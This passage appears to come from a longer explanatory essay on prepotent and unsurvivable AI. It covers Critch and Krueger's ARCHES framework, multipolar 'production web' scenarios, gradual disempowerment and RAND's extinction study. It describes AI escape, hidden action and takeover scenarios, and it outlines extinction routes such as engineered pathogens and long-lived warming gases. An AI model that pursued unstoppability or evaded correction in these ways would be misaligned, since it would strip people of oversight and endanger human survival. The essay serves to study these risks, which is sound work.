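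One of Critch's reasons is that the plan drives away people whose help would be necessary. Researchers who announce that they will take over the world and then save it will find few partners, and even a company that adopted the plan would probably have employees who objected. Critch expects people to resist any great concentration of power and encourages them to do so.

He also worries about what would happen if many laboratories had the same plan. Ten laboratories looking for principles that would make all AI safer would not trouble him, because no harm would come from one of them succeeding. But if ten laboratories were working on a safe way to take over the world, one of them might wrongly believe that it had found it. Suppose that each has an independent 5% chance of making this mistake. The chance that at least one makes it is

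1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

and one is enough, because the plan is to act before anyone else can interfere.

A single controlling AI would also leave society with what Critch calls "one point of failure". Today, if one government or company makes a terrible mistake, others can notice and respond. Nobody else would have the power to correct such a mistake if one AI controlled everything.

The plan need not produce a prepotent AI, since its makers could keep an off switch. But they would have a reason to remove it, because anyone who captured the switch could end the AI's protection or turn its power to other uses, and the makers might not trust their own successors with it. Removing the switch would be the surest way to prevent its misuse. If the AI also transformed the Earth, this attempt to guarantee safety would have made it prepotent.

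The plan's supporters can reasonably reply that shared principles restrain only those who follow them, so one laboratory that ignored them could release the AI that all the others had refused to build. A singleton could prevent this, but principles need some other means of enforcement, which Critch does not claim to have. His alternative is to work out rules for delegating tasks to AI that would keep humanity safe however many times people applied them. He told the Future of Life Institute that the most likely disasters are those for which no one in particular is responsible, and that he does not yet know how to prevent them.

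## Can many competing AI systems be prepotent together?

Many competing AI systems could be prepotent together even if people could stop any one of them. Suppose 50 rival firms each own 20 automated factories, and people can close at most 10 factories a month. People could shut down any single firm in two months. But each closure leaves customers for the other firms to win, and if those firms open 12 factories a month in response, the total keeps growing. Testing each firm separately would correctly show that people could stop it, so a separate safety test for each AI system could miss what the systems do as a group.

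Critch and Krueger's broad definition of an AI system covers a group of competing AI systems, even when rivals own them. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that one can also treat all the uses of an AI technology around the world as a single system, though he called this change of view "an actual act of effort".

Critch and Krueger count AI systems as separate, or "operationally separated", if each runs on its own physical or virtual hardware and passes information much more freely within itself than to the others. Two self-driving cars are separate because each car's cameras, computer and brakes exchange far more data with one another than with the other car. Critch and Krueger warn against treating such a group as a single agent, because this would hide the problem of how its members divide up their work. The cars can still be counted as one system when the question is what they do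 to the world rather than how to coordinate them.

AI systems need not be on the same side to be prepotent together. Critch and Krueger imagine a war between AI systems that leaves the Earth unlivable, and they count the warring systems together as one unsurvivable AI. They also consider the opposite danger, an unexpected coalition that takes power away from people. Rivalry between AI systems could help people if people could use some systems to keep others in check. Critch and Krueger want researchers to find out whether such arrangements would be manageable. If not, researchers could advise the world to build at most one very powerful AI system, or none.

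### Why one AI would become many

Critch and Krueger expect any powerful AI to end up with many owners and many copies, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Suppose that a single company has a single powerful AI system. They describe four pressures that would change this:

- Outsiders will want to own the system or share control of it, because it can affect so much.
- The creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the matter.
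- The creators can make money by selling copies.
- Other research groups will see what the system can do and want to build their own.

Outside interest and quarrels among the creators increase the number of people with a say. Sales and imitation increase the number of AI systems.

The thesis is only that these incentives will probably exist soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful system. A government might still forbid copying, or the necessary computers might cost too much for anyone else. Critch went further, telling the Future of Life Institute that it is "fanciful" to expect that a powerful system would not soon have competitors or copies.

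Progress in making AI obedient could bring the problem on sooner. Critch argues that companies can't sell a powerful AI system until the system does what customers want, and that once researchers achieve this, the technology will spread through the economy, leaving little time to work out how large numbers of these systems should interact. The argument depends on companies holding back products they can't control, which is only partly true, because a product can be useful enough to sell and still misbehave.

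The number of owners and systems would not matter much if people could govern them together, and Critch and Krueger cite historical examples for and against that possibility. The example for it is the 1987 agreement between governments to stop producing the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The example against it is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing companies' trading programs interacted in a way nobody had planned. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, say that the crash took over a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market in minutes. The crash is good evidence that AI systems can together do something none of their owners intended, but since people then reversed the damage, it doesn't show that they would be unable to stop such systems.

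### When no one group is responsible

Critch and Krueger classify the ways unsurvivable AI might arise, first by whether any one team was mainly responsible for developing it. If none was, they call the case uncoordinated development, or Type 1a. In their example, an AI system that manages an online platform becomes prepotent by using another group's published algorithm.

The group that built the platform could say that its system was safe at release, and the group that built the algorithm could say that its algorithm did nothing by itself. Some members of both groups might have foreseen the result, but each group still had reason to continue with its own product. Because the outcome is a single prepotent system, the example shows that separate developers could jointly create prepotent AI, but not that separate AI systems could be prepotent together.

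To prevent such cases, Critch and Krueger want trusted assessments of whether publicly available algorithms and hardware could become dangerous in combination. This would be a large task, since 1,000 published algorithms form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A reviewer could dismiss most of these quickly, but would need some theory of which abilities are dangerous together.

Critch and Russell describe a smaller harm caused by many users of one algorithm. The algorithm predicts whether a person is likely to be arrested, and employers use it to reject applicants. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to meet their basic needs. The police use the same predictions to choose whom to investigate, and the arrests they make feed into the next predictions. Nobody intended this cycle, but it is far from prepotent, since the employers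 and the police could end it by agreeing to stop using the algorithm.

### An economy without people

Critch and Krueger's better example of joint prepotence is an economy of automated firms. Idealists first set up companies run entirely by software, hoping to make finance, manufacturing or supply chains more efficient or more transparent. These companies outcompete the ones that people run. Other automated companies then move into mining, oil drilling and forestry. This last step matters most because it lets the automated firms supply one another with raw materials.

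If some combination of these firms could sustain and expand itself without people, humanity could not stop it by refusing to work for the firms or buy from them. Critch and Krueger say that this "could constitute prepotence for the collective machine economy". They credit Alan Turing with the argument, although the passage they quote from his 1951 lecture is about machines that outthink people and doesn't mention trade.

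Critch told the story in more detail in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies buy software that recommends better business decisions, and managers find that it can manage their staff for them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, increasingly trade with one another, and robotic manufacturers join them. Critch calls this group a "production web", and it needs nothing from any company outside it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced almost all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

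Few people object at first, because the companies sell them plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and the low prices make it hard to persuade a court that anyone has been harmed. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, people can't stop them.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of losing their business to digital currencies. He calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Likewise, if one company refused to automate, a competitor would take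 its customers. Critch concludes that correcting or shutting down a particular AI system might not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

The three stories illustrate this idea but are not evidence for it, because Critch chose how each one ends. Real competition can raise safety standards or lower them, and he acknowledges that both have happened.

### Why would the owners allow it?

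The production web is puzzling if each company's AI faithfully serves its shareholders. Shareholders presumably want to stay alive and in charge, so it is unclear why thousands of obedient AI systems would produce a result that all the shareholders hate.

One possible explanation is that companies that serve nobody grow faster. Suppose that a company's equipment produces goods worth 30% of the equipment's value each year, and that 10% of the equipment wears out. If the company reinvests a share s of what it produces, its yearly growth is

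0.3 × s − 0.1

A company that gives its owners 60% of its output and reinvests the rest grows by 2% a year, while one that reinvests everything grows by 20%. If they start at the same size, the second is about five times as large as the first after ten years.

But the owners don't need 60%. A company that gave them 1% would grow 19.7% a year, and after ten years would be less than 3% smaller than the company that gave them nothing. In a rich enough economy, 1% might support everyone in comfort. So the cost of providing for people does not explain why competition would push them aside.

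People might lose control of competing AI systems because staying in charge slows them down. If a company's directors want to approve every important deal, they may manage ten a day while a rival's software closes thousands. The directors could then tell their AI to stop asking for approval, and it would be obeying them when it did. Control could also fade through small errors. If a company revised its AI's instructions 1,000 times, and each revision kept 99.9% of what the owners wanted, only about 37% would be left (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). This assumes that the errors accumulate and nobody corrects them, though attentive owners would try to.

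All the directors might prefer a slower race, but any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. This is a coordination problem like carbon emissions, and people could solve it by acting together. The owners' failure to agree can therefore explain how the production web grows, but it isn't enough to make the web prepotent.

### At what point would people be unable to stop it?

As long as the automated firms need human workers, a unanimous humanity could halt them by refusing to work. If the firms need human customers, people could stop buying. Critch and Krueger's condition assumes that all humans agree to stop, including the firms' shareholders and directors, who could order the firms to close if the software still obeyed them.

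People would lose the power to strike only when the economy became self-sufficient. This means that for every essential input i, including spare parts and repairs,

amount made without people(i) ≥ amount used(i)

A single exception would give people a way to stop the economy. The percentage of work that AI does is therefore a poor guide to prepotence. People might do only 1% of the work and still be able to stop the economy, if that 1% was essential. If the firms then automated it, people would lose that power suddenly, even though automation had been gradual.

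An economy could become unstoppable slightly before it was self-sufficient, because a strike takes time to work. Suppose that only people can make computer chips, and that each chip lasts five years. If people closed the chip factories, the firms could run for years on the chips they had, and might build their own factory in that time. The strike would succeed only if the firms ran short of working chips before they could make new ones.

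Self-sufficiency would usually not be enough for prepotence. A country that grows all its own food can still lose a war, and people might be able to cut the power lines or bomb the mines of an economy that no longer needed them. Critch and Krueger say that humanity would lose its trade leverage, but that removes only one way of stopping the firms. The production web is unstoppable only because its facilities, as Critch describes them, are also widespread, well defended and tied to people's basic needs.

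The version in which the banks automate also includes an earlier attempt to shut the production web down. Governments find that they can't without a civil war against the companies "and the people depending on them to survive", so they give up. The web is not yet prepotent at this point, because a civil war would have people on both sides and the unstoppability condition supposes that everyone wants the same thing.

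Critch and Russell's later version is harder to classify. They write that people are "unable to stop" the companies, but in their best case people do shut them down, followed by decades of hardship and possibly famine. If that shutdown was possible all along, the production web was never prepotent, even if stopping it caused terrible hardship. But if people could survive only with the companies' help, the shutdown might be a method that works in theory and is useless in practice.

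*Gradual disempowerment*

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues extend the worry beyond the economy. They argue that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over society's main systems, even if no single advance is transformative and no AI is hostile. For example, a government that collected its taxes from automated firms would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. Kulveit and colleagues believe that present trends and incentives could produce such a catastrophe, and that preventing it would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new basic research.

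AI could become prepotent without a single great advance, since many small changes could add up to a transformation of the Earth. The unstoppability condition is harder to meet. It concerns what people could do if they all agreed, while influence is the effect they have on decisions as things stand. Citizens might have no influence over a government that ignores them and still be able to bring it down by a general strike. Most of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore happen before any AI was prepotent, and some of it might never lead to prepotence.

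It could still be catastrophic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path based on such a scenario, in which AI takes over paid work until people can't afford what they need to survive. Those people might go hungry even while the AI's owners could still turn it off.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in such gradual accounts, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, because they assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption needs a defence because AI development depends on society. If millions of people lost their wages, firms would lose customers, investors might stop paying for new data centres, and angry voters might close existing ones. Progress could then stall while machines still needed human help. A defender of these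 accounts could answer that governments and other firms might replace the lost customers. That is possible, but it would have to happen early enough to keep development going.

### How long will machines need people?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that AI systems can't maintain themselves without human inputs. People currently mine the metals, ship them, build and maintain the power plants, run the chip factories, construct the data centres and lay the internet cables. All of this work, and the logistics connecting it, would have to be automated before AI could do without humanity.

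Richards and colleagues give no figures for how much human labor each of these industries uses, so we can't tell from their essay which would be hardest to automate. But their general description is hard to dispute, and much of the rapid progress since 2023 has been in software. A model that writes most of a company's code does not replace the people who mine copper or repair electrical transformers. Richards and colleagues also argue that robotics is developing much more slowly than AI, and probably will continue to, because machinery can't be copied almost instantly the way software can.

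They think this dependence protects people in two ways. One is that a superintelligent AI would understand how much it needed people and would try to preserve them, as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. This reasoning applies to an AI that thinks about its own future, but it is less reassuring about a market, where each firm might need human workers in general and still gain by replacing its own.

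The other protection is that the path to full automation would be long, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene. A unanimous humanity could use any of those chances, so this protection fits the unstoppability condition well. But real people would have to notice the step, agree that it was dangerous, and give up whatever it offered them. In Critch and Russell's story, the change is so gradual that collective action is difficult, and the characters do not recognise the turning point when they reach it.

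Critch and Russell respond to the claim that AI will always need people by pointing out that many colonies relied on a home country at first and later became independent enough to revolt. But colonists were people and could learn any trade practised at home, whereas the AI industry would first need robots able to do the work of miners and electricians. The history of colonies therefore shows that a dependent group can become independent, but it doesn't show that AI will do so.

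A better reason to doubt that the protection will last is that firms gain by removing it. Human workers cost money and slow things down, so firms benefit from automating each job people still do. But the benefit varies. If a vital machine needed only 200 specialists worldwide to repair it, their wages would be trivial and firms might never replace them. People could then keep the power to stop the economy through such jobs. This safeguard would be fragile, since an AI system that could do research cheaply might automate even those jobs.

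People could also preserve the dependence on purpose. Critch and Krueger call for coordination to keep people economically relevant. For instance, governments might agree to leave one essential stage of chip production to people. A firm could save money and escape this control by secretly automating that stage, so the agreement would need inspectors.

### Is an economy really one system?

Someone might object that if any collection of programs can be a system, AI can be called prepotent too easily. If self-building factories are prepotent, then a collection of those factories and a chess program is prepotent too, since deploying it would still transform the Earth unstoppably. In the same way, one could group every AI program in the world into a single collection and call "AI" prepotent.

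The objection is correct that calling a collection prepotent reveals nothing about a particular member. A natural remedy, which Critch and Krueger do not propose, is to look for the smallest collection that people still could not stop. Removing the chess program makes no difference, so it does not belong. If removing all the mining firms would leave the other systems without metal, at least some of those firms do belong. There may be several smallest collections, for instance if any five of 20 mining firms could supply the rest, but each would show where people might intervene.

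Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the 2021 post, suggested a way to tell when to study a market as a whole. Writing online as tkgilbert, he said that "agent-agnostic" describes cases in which roles, such as producer and consumer, explain an outcome better than the particular agents do. In such cases, one would ask whether the market has monopolies or unions and how governments regulate it. If the outcome depended mainly on one company's decisions, studying that company would be more useful.

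A group can have an enormous effect without a common purpose. Richards and colleagues mention that new kinds of plants spread rapidly in the Late Devonian period and changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species. They use this example to show that a less intelligent species can destroy a more intelligent one. It also shows that living things competing for light and soil can together transform the planet without trying to.

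The definition does not make every large industry prepotent. Critch and Russell point out that the fossil fuel industry is very difficult to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. That industry has changed the Earth a great deal, and nobody controls all of it. Yet it would shut down if everyone who works in it, owns it or buys from it agreed to end it. Similarly, an industry run by AI, even when treated as one system, would be prepotent only if it could keep going after people agreed to end it.

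## Would people survive a prepotent AI?

Critch and Krueger think that people would probably not survive a prepotent AI if nobody had taken care to keep the Earth habitable. People need air, water, warmth and food within narrow limits, and an unstoppable change to the whole planet could easily push one of these outside its limits. An AI is unsurvivable if its deployment would create conditions that the human species can't survive. Critch and Krueger do not say how much care would make a prepotent AI survivable.

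### Why they drew the line at extinction

ARCHES mostly calls unsurvivable AI "misaligned prepotent AI", or MPAI. An AI is usually called aligned if it behaves well by someone else's values, such as those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Alignment is a matter of degree, so Critch and Krueger had to decide how badly aligned a prepotent AI must be to count as misaligned. They chose extinction as the threshold, as they did when defining "existential risk", because people agree about extinction more readily than about values.

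This definition fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of "misaligned". An unstoppable AI that kept ten thousand people in cages and killed everyone else would not count as misaligned, because the species would survive. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that "unsurvivable" is a better word and that he had thought of using it for the central concept, but some readers of drafts preferred "misaligned". "Unsurvivable" also describes only an effect, so it suits an economy of rival automated firms as well as a single machine with a goal.

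### Could people die of an AI they were able to stop?

Critch and Krueger claim that any unsurvivable AI is also prepotent. The example of the deadly disease showed that this claim fits awkwardly with the impact condition. It fits the unstoppability condition more easily, provided we apply that condition to the change the AI causes rather than to the AI itself.

An AI could become prepotent while obeying every order. For example, an AI that runs chemical plants could release a gas that heats the Earth for centuries. By the time anyone measured the gas, the air would contain a fatal amount, and nobody would know how to remove it. If people ordered the AI to stop, it would stop at once, but the heating would continue until everyone was dead. The AI would have become prepotent when the gas reached the fatal amount, because from then on no group of people could stop or reverse what it had done.

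The definition of "unsurvivable" concerns the human species, so an AI that made the whole Earth deadly would still count as survivable if a colony in space could support itself indefinitely. No such colony exists yet.

Critch and Krueger also describe a middle category, "extinctive" AI, which they place between prepotent and unsurvivable AI. It would lead to human extinction even though people could have prevented this at every point along the way. An AI can be both prepotent and extinctive because people may be able to steer a change that they can't stop. Suppose that nobody can halt the spread of some automated factories, but the factories will avoid any one region that the world's governments jointly choose. If the governments argue for decades without choosing one, the factories will eventually cover every region.

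People could also die out because of an AI that they were able to stop. Suppose that AI companions are so agreeable that each generation has half as many children as the one before. Eight billion people would dwindle to fewer than one in 33 generations, or about a thousand years. Humanity could end this by giving up the companions, so the AI would not be prepotent, and the case falls outside Critch and Krueger's middle category. But people would probably lose the ability to save themselves before the end. Once the last survivors were too old to have children, nothing they decided would help unless they had some technology for producing children without parents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore separates the loss of the ability to reproduce from extinction.

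Critch and Krueger set the middle category aside, partly because they suspect that most prepotent AI would be unsurvivable anyway.

### The human fragility argument

Their reason for this suspicion is the human fragility argument. It has four premises, though they state only the first three openly:

1. People can live only within narrow physical limits.
2. Most possible states of the Earth are outside those limits.
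3. A prepotent AI would change the Earth greatly, and nobody could stop or reverse the change.
4. If nobody takes care to keep the Earth habitable, the state it ends up in will be more or less a random draw from the possible ones.

They conclude that humanity would probably not survive a prepotent AI deployed without such care. They imply the fourth premise when they say that an arbitrary prepotent AI would most likely kill everyone, just as people would die on an arbitrary planet. They add that coordinated effort would reduce the danger, but nobody has a theory rigorous enough to determine by how much.

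The first premise is hard to dispute. Critch and Krueger list what human survival depends on: oxygen, liquid water, air pressure, temperature, radiation, complex food and the absence of many poisons. Machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars, where people can't live without machines to protect them. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic work on the subject, cataclysms in the Earth's past might wipe out humans if they happened today.

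Whether the second premise holds depends on which states count as possible. Suppose people could survive somewhere on Earth as long as its average temperature stayed within a band 40 degrees wide. If every average from −200°C to 400°C were equally likely, the chance of the average falling within that band would be about 7%. But if the AI could shift the average by only a few degrees, people would almost certainly be safe from heat and cold. People also don't need the whole planet to be habitable. A prepotent AI could ruin most of it and still leave a valley or an island where some people could live.

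Critch and Krueger acknowledge that any particular way of making the Earth unsurvivable is unlikely. They argue that there are so many ways that one of them might well happen. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that human life depends on 50 independent conditions and that an unstoppable change has a 2% chance of violating each. The chance that it violates at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

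If the chance for each condition is only 0.1%, the result is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

So the same argument predicts probable extinction at one rate and probable survival at the other, and nobody has measured the real rate.

The results also assume that the conditions fail independently. If all 50 always failed together, a 2% rate for each would give a 2% chance of extinction. If no two ever failed together, the chance would be 50 × 2%, or 100%. Real conditions overlap, since heat that dried up the rivers would also ruin the harvests, and this makes the total less than the 64% that independence gives. The number 50 is also arbitrary. Food could count as one condition, or each essential nutrient could count separately, and the rates would have to change accordingly.

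The risk could also grow over time, because a prepotent AI might keep changing the planet indefinitely. If each condition had a 0.1% chance of failing *per century*, the chance that at least one failed within a thousand years would be about 39%. But if the AI transformed the Earth once and then left it alone, the danger might be largely over after the first century.

### How random would the change be?

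The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. People build an AI, usually for some human purpose, and test and change it as they use it, so it isn't a random pick from all possible machines. A company would lose customers if its machines poisoned them. The AI would also start from a planet where people already live. A planet formed at random might never have had oxygen in its air, but the Earth has plenty, so an AI would have to remove the oxygen or make it useless to deprive people of it.

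These facts protect people best from harm that appears early and affects the AI's users. They offer less protection from small changes that accumulate. If a growing network of automated industry warmed the Earth by 0.05°C a year, the total after a thousand years would be 50°C, far more than people could bear in most places. If the yearly changes were equally likely to be up or down, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical total would be

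0.05 × √1000 ≈ 1.6°C

A habitable starting point therefore helps if the changes have no consistent direction, or if something corrects them. People can now do some of the correcting. Critch compares the state of the planet to a set of knobs. People can't set them perfectly, but if a knob begins to go wrong they can gradually turn it back, as they might still do with the climate. They might lose that ability once a prepotent AI is deployed. Machines can work without breathable air or edible plants, so an industry with no human customers or workers would have no commercial reason to preserve either.

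This suggests a better version of the argument, which does not need a random draw. If a change keeps going in one direction and nobody can correct it, it will eventually pass the limits of what people can survive. The weak point is the assumption that the change keeps going. Industrial growth, for example, might level off because materials ran out, well before the last habitable place was gone.

Some researchers consider slow extinction a serious possibility. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, writes that humanity could go extinct either quickly, through a rogue AI, or gradually. The contributor thinks this could be more likely than not unless AI development changes course, but the estimate is a personal judgement, not based on a calculation.

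The argument's conclusion also covers only deployment without care, so it shows little about an AI whose makers did try to protect people. Critch and Krueger say that the chance of extinction depends on how much effort people put into safety. Almost any real developer would make some effort, so the argument's main use is to shift the burden of proof to anyone who wants to deploy a prepotent AI, who would need to show that their effort was enough.

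### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an argument for extinction has to explain more than a huge disaster, because people live in many places and some might adapt. RAND examined this problem in a 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, who also assessed ways of countering a rogue AI, worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician.

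In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that his team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. The team then looked for a scenario that would disprove this. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

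Vermeer's team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. If the AI targeted the places with the most material to burn, the fires would still produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

A pandemic was more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the AI would have to infect or kill in some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND could not determine whether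 a pandemic was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

The team found that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough for people to live. The Sociable reported that RAND called this a "true extinction threat" that might refute the team's hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

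An AI could also combine methods, for instance by releasing a less deadly disease and then using nuclear weapons on the surviving population centres. A small group that lived through one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept running after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps even unintentionally, but that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. He opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

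The human fragility argument is about side effects, so it would be much weaker if extinction couldn't happen by accident. But RAND's finding depends partly on people being able to interfere. The Sociable reports that RAND ruled out unintentional heating on this scale because the actor would have to hide the work from human observers, which a prepotent AI would not need to do. Suppose an unstoppable industry leaked a million tonnes of one of these gases each year as waste. After 300 years it would have released 300 million tonnes, most of which might still be in the air. People could measure the leak from the beginning, find the factories responsible and still be unable to close them. The industry would not need to aim at extinction, and if it was already self-sufficient, it would not need people to maintain it.

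RAND's study still makes the second premise less convincing. Vermeer's team considered weapons and gases that would transform the planet terribly, and usually found that some people would survive. An AI could therefore far exceed the impact condition without making the Earth unsurvivable.

### Does losing control lead to extinction?

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts worry people could cause a catastrophe by turning AI into a weapon or by losing control of it. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND neglected the second danger. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), it argues that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take over. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. The group adds that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction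 by any means and over any length of time.

This is a good objection to treating RAND's three cases as a test of whether humanity could survive a prepotent AI. The survivors in those cases have time to isolate themselves or move to the poles, but a ruler who wanted them dead could keep looking for them. One commenter replied that the Observatory had moved the goalposts and should have described a concrete method. The Observatory answered that a ruler could order one part of the population to kill another, which takes little technology, as genocides have shown.

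But an AI that could kill everyone might not do so. Most of the Dutch survived the German occupation, although the occupiers murdered most of the country's Jews. The Observatory's argument shows that human survival would depend on the AI's goals, if it had any. The argument applies less well to a prepotent technology with no goals, such as a market or a self-copying machine, which would not hunt for survivors. Such a technology would cause extinction only if pollution, the loss of farmland or some other side effect reached everyone.

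### An unstoppable AI that looked after everyone

Critch accepts that a prepotent AI could be benign. He gave the Future of Life Institute the example of an AI that builds infrastructure around the world to take care of people's health and education, perhaps forever. Some people would be frightened that nobody could stop the AI, and he suggested that their fear alone might make it harmful. Others might object on principle. He thought people might conclude, after enough reflection on human autonomy, that an AI they could not stop was fundamentally wrong.

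In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish a loss of control from a loss of autonomy. Under a loss of control, AI has political power over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. Under a loss of autonomy, people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. They count only the loss of autonomy as an existential risk. Critch's benign AI could cause either kind of loss. If people could still steer it, they might decide what its schools taught and where it built its hospitals.

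Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also describe four ways people might survive extremely powerful AI, any one of which would be enough. Scientific barriers could prevent anyone from building it, or humanity could ban the research. If somebody built it anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying people, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each of the four had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be about 6%. If one cause made them fail together, that chance could be as high as 50%.

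Once a prepotent AI was running, three of these protections would already have failed, because somebody would have built it, no ban would have prevented that, and nobody could disable it. People's survival would then depend on its goals or, if it had none, on how it worked. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect the goals of powerful AI to conflict with ours, partly because resources are scarce and partly because people will try to control it. The second reason might be weaker for a prepotent AI, since people's attempts to control it would not threaten it.

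### Should anyone build a guardian?

Critch advises against ever building prepotent AI, even with good intentions. He thinks almost every prepotent AI people could conceivably make would be unsurvivable, and that a safe one would have to lead to a "keyhole" of futures in which everything people need stays within limits. He admits he might be confused and that making it safe might turn out to be easy.

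Critch knows many people who hold the opposite view, that humanity may destroy itself and so should build a machine that controls the Earth and protects people from one another. As with the plan for a first AI that prevents all others, he accepts the logic but thinks acting on it is very dangerous, because "if we aim and miss, we definitely, definitely die".

The case for a guardian is strongest over long periods. Suppose that humanity has a 1% chance of destroying itself each century, and that a guardian AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone when people deploy it but would otherwise keep them safe forever. Over one century, people would do much better without the guardian. Over a hundred centuries, their chance of surviving without it would be

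0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

compared with 80% with it. The guardian would become the safer choice after about 22 centuries. These numbers are invented, and they favour the guardian by assuming that people never learn to reduce the other risks and that the guardian never goes wrong later. They also assume that people must choose now. If waiting a century would cut the guardian's chance of failure from 20% to 10%, it would be worth the 1% risk.

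Critch and Krueger ask why people should not build AI that is highly beneficial but not prepotent. Such AI could help prevent pandemics and other disasters while people could still turn it off. Making it unstoppable would add protection only against people who might turn it off by mistake or for bad reasons, and humanity would lose the ability to correct the AI's mistakes.

Whether people could run a prepotent AI safely depends partly on how well they manage dangerous technology in general, and Critch and Krueger cite two bodies of research on this. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that disasters are to be expected in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. If AI turned the whole world into such a system, his theory would predict catastrophic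 failure. But research on high-reliability organisations suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an incident.

A prepotent AI might run forever, so a few decades without a disaster would be weak evidence of its long-term safety. A system with a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 61% chance of avoiding one for 50 years, so its managers could easily believe they had solved the problem. Its chance of avoiding one for a thousand years is about one in 23,000. Organisations with good safety records learn from small failures, and their staff can halt work when something looks wrong. Crews on aircraft carriers, for example, can suspend landings while they clear the deck. The operators of a prepotent AI might still notice small failures and influence what it did next, but they could not halt it while they worked out what had gone wrong.

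## Is prepotence a line anyone could watch for?

People could watch for signs that an AI system was becoming prepotent, but testing the system by itself would not be enough. Whether it is prepotent also depends on people's ability to stop it, which may change even if the system stays the same. If a warning came only once the system was prepotent, it would be too late to stop it.

### What developers could get wrong

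Critch and Krueger wrote for AI developers, so they sort the ways people might deploy an unsurvivable AI by what its developers knew and intended. They ask these questions in order, and the first "yes" decides how they classify the case:

1. Was no single team mainly responsible for developing the AI? They call this uncoordinated development, and the machine economy is an example.
2. Did the team fail to recognise that the AI was prepotent or would become so? This is unrecognised prepotence.
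3. Did the team fail to recognise that people could not survive the AI? This is unrecognised misalignment.
4. Did the deployment happen without the team's permission? This is involuntary deployment.

If every answer is "no", the team knowingly allowed the deployment. The team might not care about human survival, or it might have accepted a confusing moral argument, perhaps one that an AI produced.

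Unrecognised misalignment could occur if a well-meaning team built an unstoppable AI to benefit the world permanently and overestimated its safety. Involuntary deployment could occur while researchers were studying an AI they already knew to be dangerous. They might release it by mistake, hackers or soldiers might steal it, or it might escape. Critch and Krueger compare an accidental release to a nuclear power plant meltdown, for which somebody is responsible even though nobody intended it.

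A team that recognised neither its AI's prepotence nor the danger to human survival would count under unrecognised prepotence, because the first question is whether the team recognised prepotence. This order makes sense because a team that thinks people can stop its AI will plan its safety work on that assumption. It might release the AI with known faults, expecting to correct them later. Critch and Krueger therefore think an AI whose prepotence nobody recognised is relatively likely to be unsurvivable.

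### Before release or after it

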